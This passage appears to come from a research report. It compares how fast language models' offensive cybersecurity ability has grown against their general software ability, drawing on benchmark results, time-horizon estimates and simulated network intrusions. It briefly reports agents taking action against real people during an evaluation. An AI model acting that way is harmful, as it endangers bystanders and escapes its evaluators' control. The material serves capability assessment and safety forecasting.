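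A low partial correlation would count against the narrow claim that coding skill in particular drives security skill. It would not refute Anthropic's version of the by-product view, which attributes Mythos Preview's security abilities to better code, reasoning and autonomy together, because all three contribute to a general index. On the separate-skill view, many models should do much better or worse at security than their general ability predicts, depending on how much their developers trained them for it.

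### Security tests across model sizes

Comparing models from one family avoids some of these difficulties, because the developer and often the training method stay the same as the size changes. The most useful study would test every size on both general and security programming tasks, but no large study of this kind seems to exist. Most available studies test only security tasks.

An early example is the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), which tested 14 models on 15 new challenges. The models included Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The challenges covered every category of attacker behaviour in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and four were kept secret so that future models could not memorise them. Each challenge was run with several prompts, at least ten times per prompt, and only the best prompt's results were kept. The leading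 models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed challenges across several areas of offensive work, while smaller open models failed most of them.

The pattern is consistent with a general factor, but it would also appear if the larger models had been trained on more security material. All 15 of the benchmark's challenges are offensive security tasks, so it offers no coding score for comparison. Its security scores can also misrepresent ability, because small changes to the prompt had large effects and OpenAI's o1 models did poorly because their safety filters blocked the work. Such refusals also weaken the correlation between coding and security scores.

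Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven very small open models, with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on two offensive programming tasks. Success did not rise in a straight line with size, and the formulation of the task affected it more than the prompting technique did. Under the S-shaped curve, scores on any test stay near zero until a model's ability approaches the test's difficulty, and an easier formulation lowers that difficulty, so these results don't show a threshold special to security.

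The largest Qwen3 model that Zhuo and colleagues tested beat the smallest on average across three capture-the-flag collections but only matched it on Cybench. The same reasoning may explain this difference, because Cybench was probably too hard for both models.

By contrast, when Santos de Moura and colleagues asked Qwen models for a single program, model size made no significant difference to the gap between functionality and security. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may be better at solving a security puzzle and still leave out the same precautions as a smaller one when the prompt doesn't mention security.

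If someone does run both kinds of task on one family, the formula behind the capabilities index gives a precise prediction to test. Let c and s now be a model's scores on a coding test and a security test, as shares between 0 and 1. If a single ability determines both, then solving the formula for that ability and substituting gives

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha_c}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \alpha_s (D_c - D_s)$$

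The logarithms are the log-odds of success. All the models should lie on one straight line in a plot of security log-odds against coding log-odds, even if the two raw scores rise at very different times, as in the invented table above. A model that had learned to code better without getting better at security would lie below the line.

Models of different sizes within one family would probably lie close to such a line whether or not the two skills are related, because both improve with size. This is Kearns's objection to the general factor, applied to a single family. Comparing sizes can show how much security ability a developer gains by scaling up a model, which is useful for forecasting, but only a training experiment can show whether coding ability itself contributes.

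## Whether offensive ability grows as fast as general software ability

Time horizons measure both general software ability and offensive security ability by how long tasks take skilled people, so researchers can compare their growth directly. METR publishes horizons for software tasks, while Lyptus Research and the AI Security Institute (AISI) publish them for offensive security tasks. In the most closely matched comparison, offensive ability grew almost as fast as software ability until early 2026, when two models scored well above the offensive trend.

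### How researchers measured growth

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), software horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected the horizons of recent models downward by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, compared with about eight doublings in two years at the faster rate, so the correction changes the rate only slightly.

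Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive security. Peters, in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, describes Lyptus as a not-for-profit safety research group based in Australia, formed as a result of his own grant-funded work. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus tested 15 models, from GPT-2 to models of early 2026, and ten security professionals calibrated the estimates of how long each task takes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* adds that the study used 291 tasks and a budget of two million tokens. The tasks came from seven collections. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives their lengths:

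| Collection | What the model has to do | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Write short terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turn a plain request into a terminal command | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Solve beginners' capture-the-flag tasks | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU-CTF | Solve competition tasks | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | Solve professional competition tasks | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |
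| CVEBench | Reproduce attacks on published vulnerabilities | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Trigger a known memory error | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Lyptus found that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 8.6 doublings in seven years. A 30-second horizon reflects skill at terminal commands and a three-hour horizon reflects skill at competition tasks and real vulnerabilities, so the longer trend assumes that these very different activities belong on one scale. It also depends heavily on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the only models in the study from before 2024. Both weaknesses affect the rate since 2024 less.

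AISI uses its own set of self-contained tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the task lengths come from timing experts on over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI mostly reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

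An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% horizon, but the two can still double at the same rate. Researchers usually assume that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h_{50} - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls with length. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives

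$$h_{80} = h_{50} \cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time. AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months at both levels fits this. If newer models are also more consistent on tasks they can do, β rises and the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon.

### Comparing the rates

AISI also fitted a curve to METR's software results, using leading models from OpenAI's o1-preview onwards, and found a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% reliability. The table converts all the estimates to months and shows by what factor the horizon would grow in a year.

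| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | Software | 50% | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | Software | 50% | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| AISI's fit to METR's results, since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Offensive | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Offensive | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
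| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | Offensive | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026, since late 2024 | Offensive | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

The two AISI estimates since late 2024 are the best to compare because they cover about the same period at the same success rate. They differ by half a month. Leaving out any single model puts the offensive estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software estimate of 4.2. AISI and METR did not test exactly the same models, so the difference may come from the choice of models.

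METR's and Lyptus's estimates since 2024 suggest a much larger difference, with software horizons growing four times as much in a year as offensive horizons. However, the same METR results give a doubling time of 2.9 or 4.2 months depending on the starting date, the models and the success rate. Such choices could also account for much of the difference between the two fields.

Lyptus's token limit probably also made growth look slower than it was. AISI notes that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed limit lowers their results more than those of older models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens. If the limit had affected only the newest models, raising it this far would add about 1.8 doublings to the roughly four that Lyptus measured since early 2024, and shorten the doubling time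 to about four months. Older models would have gained something too, so this is the largest justifiable correction.

Both pairs of estimates show offensive ability growing before April 2026, although the start-up founders thought in early 2025 that it had stood still. Neither pair shows it growing faster than software ability. Similar growth rates are consistent with the by-product view, but equal investment in training for both kinds of work would also produce them.

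### Why the levels are harder to compare

One field can grow as fast as another and still lag behind it. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, compared with Lyptus's 3.2 hours on offensive tasks. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{12}{3.2} \approx 1.9$$

At one doubling every 5.7 months, the offensive horizon would take about 11 months to grow from 3.2 to 12 hours. The lag is shorter if measured from when the software horizon was 3.2 hours, which would have been less than six months earlier at METR's rate of one doubling every 89 days. Both figures are rough because the two horizons come from different tasks, token budgets and estimates of human time.

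The choice of tasks alone can produce a gap of this size. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found a 50% horizon of 3.38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 90% interval of 1.77 to 9.25 hours. The model's offensive horizon is about as long as its horizon on these puzzles, which are unrelated to security. The study also found that giving GPT-5 a system for working as an agent raised its horizon from 0.56 to 1.44 hours.

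With a larger token budget, GPT-5.3 Codex's result rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, an increase nearly as large as the whole gap between software and offensive tasks for Opus 4.6. But the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in Lyptus's collections takes a person 6.8 hours. According to the unsigned summary, Lyptus also reran only the tasks that the model had failed. A second attempt can succeed by luck, so some of the increase may not come from the extra tokens.

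Estimates of how long tasks take humans are a third source of error. In the study that preceded Lyptus's, Peters based many of these estimates on Cybench, which reports the fastest team's time. A typical expert would need longer. Peters found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. In the discussion under *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, he agreed that the Cybench times could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

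Errors in the human times distort the level more than the growth rate. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Peters's two studies show this pattern. Extrapolating back from Lyptus's 3.2 hours at its own growth rate gives a horizon of a little over an hour for mid-2025, about twelve times what Peters had measured. Yet the first study, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), puts the doubling time at roughly five months, close to Lyptus's 5.7 months. The tasks and the number of attempts also changed between the studies, so the human times explain only part of the difference in level.

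### The jump in exploit development

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's estimated trends in spring 2026. AISI could not tell whether this was a single break or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt within the token limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. When a model rarely fails, its results give little information about how long a task must be before the model starts to fail.

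Software horizons seem to have jumped less. When AISI added Mythos Preview to its fit of METR's results, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4 months. This is weak evidence that the model improved more at offensive work than at software, because a single model can't change a fitted trend very much and AISI gives no updated offensive estimate for comparison.

Epoch AI avoided part of the problem by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, some of them much harder, into an index of security ability called the Cyber-ECI, using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, meaning the trend would have reached that score about 7 months later. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The 90% intervals are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to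 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the gap between the two models is much less certain than the central estimates suggest.

Some of the disagreement about whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good arose because some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which did score close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

The jump in the index came largely from four sources: AISI's practice networks, a set of financial programs called SCONE-Bench, and two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These are stricter about what counts as success than the older tests:

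| Benchmark | Material | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 capture-the-flag tasks | Recovering the hidden flag |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Causing a crash that does not happen in the repaired version |
| ExploitBench | 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Gaining up to 16 capabilities, with full marks for running the attacker's own code |
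| ExploitGym | 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs | Running the attacker's own code, with no credit for anything less |

All the tests except Cybench give the model a description of the vulnerability, so they test exploitation and not discovery. The older tests quickly became too easy, as results on Cybench show. In August 2024, the best models solved Cybench tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes, according to Zhang and colleagues. Mythos Preview essentially reaches the maximum score. It does the same on CyberGym, where Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 74%.

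A crash shows that the flaw is real and that the model can reach it, but an attacker usually wants control. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 capabilities that mark progress towards control, such as reading memory that should be off limits, and keeps the usual protections on. A model that gained eight of them on every vulnerability would score 50% on ExploitBench, whereas a model that always stopped halfway would score zero on ExploitGym, even with the usual protections off. ExploitGym scores can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, while ExploitBench scores reflect the earlier progress.

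ExploitGym also contains many vulnerabilities that do not allow an attacker to run code. Its makers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the 898 vulnerabilities probably do. Epoch AI therefore treats 65%, or about 584, as the most a model could exploit. A model that exploited 292 would have a raw score of 33% and an adjusted score of 50%. The 65% figure is a guess, but Epoch AI reports that any maximum of 50% or more gives much the same results.

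Language models were already getting better at developing exploits before Mythos Preview. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes experiments from January in which agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. However, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded in Anthropic's test on Firefox. When exploit ability appears to jump therefore depends on how hard the target is.

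### Whether discovery improved as much

The evidence on discovery is weaker because Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, including companies that had used Mythos Preview on their own software. The counts were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Both counts will probably rise, since public records lag behind discovery.

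Such a rise does not necessarily mean the model was better at finding flaws. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the project, so much more computation went into the search than before. If a company searches 3.6 times as much code with the same model, it can find 3.6 times as many flaws. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give an older and a newer model the same code and budget.

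The small open models in Fort's tests recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, which partly supports this objection. However, the models did not have to search a codebase to find those flaws.

The result from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is better evidence. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, so the easier flaws were gone. Mythos Preview found one new low-severity vulnerability and reported four false ones. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview, but a single codebase is a narrow basis for that conclusion, and people had inspected this one so heavily that there may have been little left for any model to find.

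Anthropic's partners were more impressed. Mozilla likened the model to elite security researchers, though it saw no new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Both companies received free access, and neither reported a comparison of models on a fixed budget.

An internal Anthropic benchmark, in which models must find a flaw in open-source projects and trigger at least a crash, comes closer to a controlled comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 61.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Mythos 5 in 80%. The ratio of successes to failures was about twice as high for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.8. That looks like a real difference in ability, though the test combines discovery with some exploitation and Anthropic has not published it.

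Models may have improved most clearly at telling real flaws from false alarms. Epoch AI notes that a model that can build an exploit can also use it to check its own report, and Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both remarked on how few false alarms there were. Four of the five curl reports were wrong, so that result hardly proves the improvement by itself, but five reports are a small sample. If models have generally become better at this sorting, that helps defenders even if the models are no better at finding flaws.

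The evidence supports the view that offensive abilities improve unevenly. Exploit development clearly sped up in spring 2026. Vulnerability discovery also improved, probably from a higher starting level, but nobody has measured the improvement well.

### From single tasks to whole networks

All the horizons above come from self-contained tasks, but a real attack requires many such tasks in sequence, with decisions in between. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* therefore argues for testing complete operations as well as separate skills. Its benchmark counts a run as a success only if the model completes the whole scenario. Mythos 5 did so in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never did.

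Mythos Preview did far better on single tasks. It solved 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025, and it solved the institute's six longest tasks every time. A model can thus be close to perfect on tasks that take an expert a working day and still fail at most operations that combine such tasks.

AISI's practice networks show a similar gap. In both networks it used in spring 2026, the model started with access to a small, undefended company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on The Last Ones, but the results show that complete attacks had become possible but not reliable, even with 100 million tokens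 per attempt, forty times the limit on AISI's single tasks.

By the end of 2026, OpenAI's newest models had become reliable on a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, where the model had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one more cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

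The newer of the two successful models was also much faster and cheaper to run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. Much of it resembles ordinary research and programming, which fits the by-product view, but one cannot tell from the result how OpenAI trained the models.

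A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login credentials. The results therefore show what the models could do after a partial break-in, but give little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a standard Windows protection, and no security team was watching the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK body that advises organisations on security, warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

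Other conditions, such as the lack of internet access, made the test harder. AISI had tightened its rules on internet access after an incident, reported in August, in which agents took action against real people during a cyber evaluation. It paused its highest-risk tests until it had made the changes, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An attacker would usually have internet access, and could also use a better agent system or a larger budget. AISI therefore regards the result as a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

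Infosecurity Magazine concludes that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways to attack a network. AISI's results do not establish this, because AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. Mythos Preview's mixed record on the two easier networks makes the conclusion plausible. But that record dates from the spring, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

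These results are also hard to turn into a growth rate, because on a single network a moderate gain in ability can be enough to take a model from always failing to always succeeding. AISI called the pace since April 2026 striking and saw no evidence that it would slow. When it published its doubling times, it excluded its networks because it had only two. To compare the Astra models' offensive progress with their progress in software, researchers would need many long operations of different lengths, reliable human times for each, and software tasks long enough that the same models still sometimes fail.

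Switching from chatbots to agents can also make models' security ability seem to grow faster than it does. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes capture-the-flag tasks that people found very difficult even with eight hours and the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. Both the models and the way people used them changed in between, so the result is strong evidence that the tasks became accessible, but not that the models' underlying security ability grew as quickly.

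## Whether security ability is a by-product of general training or is trained for

Offensive scores have risen, but the results on practice networks do not show why. General training could be the cause, as Anthropic says it was for Mythos Preview, or developers could have trained their models on security tasks. Scores can also rise without any change to the model. The agent software, which gives a model its tools and tracks its work, may have improved, or evaluators may have allowed a larger inference budget.

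Each explanation predicts something that researchers can look for:

- If general training is the cause, scores should rise from one release to the next even when the developer keeps security tasks out of both.
- If security training is the cause, a model without it should lag behind models that program equally well.
- If agent software is the cause, the same model should score higher with new software.
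- If the budget is the cause, the same model with the same software should score higher when it may use more tokens.

Developers and evaluators usually change several of these things at once. The most useful evidence comes from the few cases where they did not.

### Two Claude models without security training

According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic intentionally avoided training Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. Comparing the two models comes close to testing the by-product view, because general ability improved a great deal between them. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering benchmark.

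Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives security results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which was then the company's strongest model for security work. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the new model closed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
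| ExploitBench, average capabilities gained (of 16) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model must find a flaw before exploiting it, while the Firefox test and ExploitBench supply known flaws. Anthropic ran nine CyScenarioBench scenarios, so its percentages are not comparable with results on other selections of scenarios.

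The table's figure of 38.5% for Opus 4.8 is doubtful, because Anthropic has also given 61.5% on what appears to be the same OSS-Fuzz test. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them may be the share of targets on which the model scored nothing. If 61.5% is correct, the improvement was 18 points instead of 41, but Opus 5 still covered 97% of the distance.

If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, the results strongly support the by-product view for finding flaws and also support it for much of exploit development. On ExploitBench, the average number of capabilities gained nearly doubled, while complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. The long chain of steps in an exploit could explain this jump without any security training.

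AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly secured networks. It completed one network, The Last Ones, in eight of ten attempts. On a newer network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it averaged fewer steps than the two Mythos models. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so attackers probably need persistence more than skill at building new exploits.

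Opus 5 programs about as well as Mythos 5 but is still much weaker at exploiting vulnerabilities. The coding comparison uses Fable 5, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes as the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench and came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, another coding test. This pattern is what we would expect if security is a separate skill, provided that Mythos 5 had security training that Opus 5 lacked. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 did not say whether that was the case.

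Mythos 5 may also be a larger model. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but it charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5. A larger model could be better at the longest and most inventive tasks without standing out on coding benchmarks. The gap remained in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

### What "not trained on cyber tasks" leaves open

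A developer can keep security exercises out of training and still teach a model a lot about security. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It says it removed duplicates and filtered the data, but does not say that it removed writing about security. The training data runs to May 2026, so it may include published accounts of the exploits that Mythos Preview built that spring. The text generated by other models could also pass on some of those models' security knowledge.

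Reinforcement learning on related tasks is harder to classify. Suppose a developer rewards a model for repairing memory errors in C programs. The model practises reproducing a crash, inspecting memory with a debugger and tracing a bad value back to its source, and developing an exploit begins with much the same steps. The developer may classify this training as software repair, and could then truthfully say that the model had no cyber training.

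Even a little security practice can improve a model's performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had an open coding model with 32 billion parameters attempt 54 beginner capture-the-flag tasks, then trained it on its own 33 successful attempts. The model did consistently better on 36 other tasks from the same competition, even though it had trained only on solutions it could already produce. A few security exercises in a large training programme might therefore affect security scores, although this experiment only shows improvement on very similar tasks.

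Anthropic says only that Opus 5's security skill "likely" comes from general improvement. It uses the same word about Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model that built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. Anthropic inferred the cause from what it left out of training, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

Outsiders have little evidence about whether security ability is trained for. The description of the training data in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is almost word for word the same as the one for Opus 5, so it cannot explain why their security skills differ. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, or full training data and methods of Opus 5. Testing the finished model, as AISI did, does not show how many security texts or exercises were used to train it.

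A developer could answer the question by training the same model twice, once with security exercises and once without. A third version, trained without security exercises or writing about security, would show how much the model had learned from that writing. Testing all three on ordinary programming would also show whether a developer can limit security skill without harming coding ability.

### A code model with ordinary security scores

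Meta built Code World Model, an open 32-billion-parameter model, specifically to write and reason about code. It does better on software engineering tests than other open models of its size and is competitive with some larger ones. If coding skill alone carried over strongly to security, Code World Model should also stand out on security tasks.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model with three other open models. In the practical tests, each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge and received credit if any attempt succeeded.

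| Model | Security knowledge questions | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Steps completed on practice machines | Exploit challenges solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |

The practice machines come from Hack The Box, a training platform for security testers. Meta told the models what kinds of vulnerability were present and, when a model failed a step, gave it the answer so it could try the next step. Even so, no model took over any of the ten machines.

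This is weaker evidence against transfer than it first appears. On Cybench, Code World Model matched a model 15 times its size, since Qwen3-Coder, which is also a coding model, has 480 billion parameters. The difference in computation is much smaller, because Qwen3-Coder uses only about 35 billion parameters per token. A general model of the same size from the same developer would be a better comparison. Meta's exploit challenges were also too hard for all four models, and a difference between one success and two means very little.

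According to Meta, the models failed at exploitation because they lost track of long sequences of steps, guessed when they should have used a debugger, and could not go beyond well-documented techniques. The first two problems could also hold a model back in ordinary software work. Code training may therefore help less than training that makes a model more careful and persistent. That would fit Anthropic's version of the by-product view, in which security ability comes from improvements in reasoning and autonomy as well as code.

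### What security training adds to small models

IBM trained its CyberPal 2.0 models, which AISLE's marketing cites, specifically for security. They have 4 to 20 billion parameters and are built from open Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers started with about 403,000 security questions and answers, drawn largely from public catalogues of attacks and weaknesses. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote answers as step-by-step explanations, using formats that experts had checked and evidence from documents and web searches. The researchers then trained the small models on the result.

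Reported gains on security benchmarks average 7% to 14%. At matching flaws to categories of weakness, the 20-billion-parameter model came first, ahead of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's specialised Sec-Gemini v1. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, came second. General ability cannot explain that ranking, because a model that small is far weaker than o1 at most other things.

But CyberPal 2.0 is meant for defenders who investigate threats, and its main tests measure knowledge and classification. Its training material covers the same kinds of catalogue as the tests. The frontier models it was compared with were old by 2026, and all the researchers work for IBM.

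Zhuo and colleagues trained models on simulated CTF sessions, which are closer to offensive work, and this also raised scores. In both cases, targeted training improved skills that general training had left weak in small models. Larger general models may gain less from it because they have already learned more of the material and are better at working out the rest.

### The same model with more computation

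Wei and colleagues also measured how much an attacker could gain from less than $36 of computation, or eight hours on one H100, a processor used in AI data centres. Their coding model initially solved 58% of the 36 beginners' tasks in a single attempt. The most effective use of the extra computation was to have the model review each failed attempt and revise its instructions before trying again. This raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

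Much of the gain probably comes from counting several attempts instead of one. If the model had a 58% chance of solving every task on each independent attempt, it would solve

$$1 - (1 - 0.58)^2 \approx 82\%$$

within two attempts. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repetition helps less than this. An attacker also can't always repeat an attempt. It is easy to start again with a private copy of a program, but a login page may lock after a few failures.

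Agent software also affected performance. When told to redesign its own workflow, the model found versions that beat the original, although results varied a lot between rounds. Strong models may gain less from simple changes to it. On ExploitBench, software that told Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised the model's average only from 9.62 to 10.14 capabilities.

Larger inference budgets can greatly improve success on harder tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI tested models with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, while its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the full limit cost about $10 on average. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older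 ones.

This can make transfer look weaker than it is. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 points each. Suppose that an older model scores 3% at the lower limit and gains only 2 points per doubling, and that the newer model differs from it only in having had more general coding training:

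| Budget per attempt | Older model | Newer model | Measured transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
| 50 million tokens | 12% | 30% | 18 points |

The older model's figures are invented, but the same training can look almost useless at one budget and very effective at the other. A researcher who tested only at the lower budget might conclude that coding ability had not carried over. Coding scores would not reveal that the budget was too low if, as McFadyen and colleagues found, they respond less to very large budgets.

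Larger budgets are therefore not a complete explanation. A model has to be able to use the extra tokens, and many older models started repeating themselves or lost track of what they had tried. AISI gave the models software that condensed their earlier work so they could continue for longer. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from that software, but newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of software, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends largely on the model.

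### How much of the rise each explanation covers

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports one of the steepest recorded rises in security performance. Leading models' success rate on the company's hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% late that autumn. The company credits better reasoning, better-curated training data and better agent software. Both the models and the software changed between measurements, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The better-curated data could also include security material.

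Anthropic ran both Opus models on ExploitBench with the benchmark's own software and a limit of 300 turns per attempt, so neither better software nor a higher turn limit can explain the rise from 2 to 99 complete exploits. Opus 5 may have used more tokens per turn, but most of the rise must come from changes in the model. If Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of training, as it says, general training is the best explanation, as long as "general" includes security writing and related software tasks.

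Deliberate security training could explain some or all of the remaining gap to Mythos 5. That remainder is close to zero for finding flaws. For complete exploits, it ranges from a quarter of the full gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on ExploitBench to about two-thirds on OSS-Fuzz, where the numbers are very small. These figures are upper limits on the effect of security training, because a difference in model size could also explain some or all of the remainder. They apply only to Anthropic's models. Other developers may rely more on security training, which clearly makes a large difference for small models.

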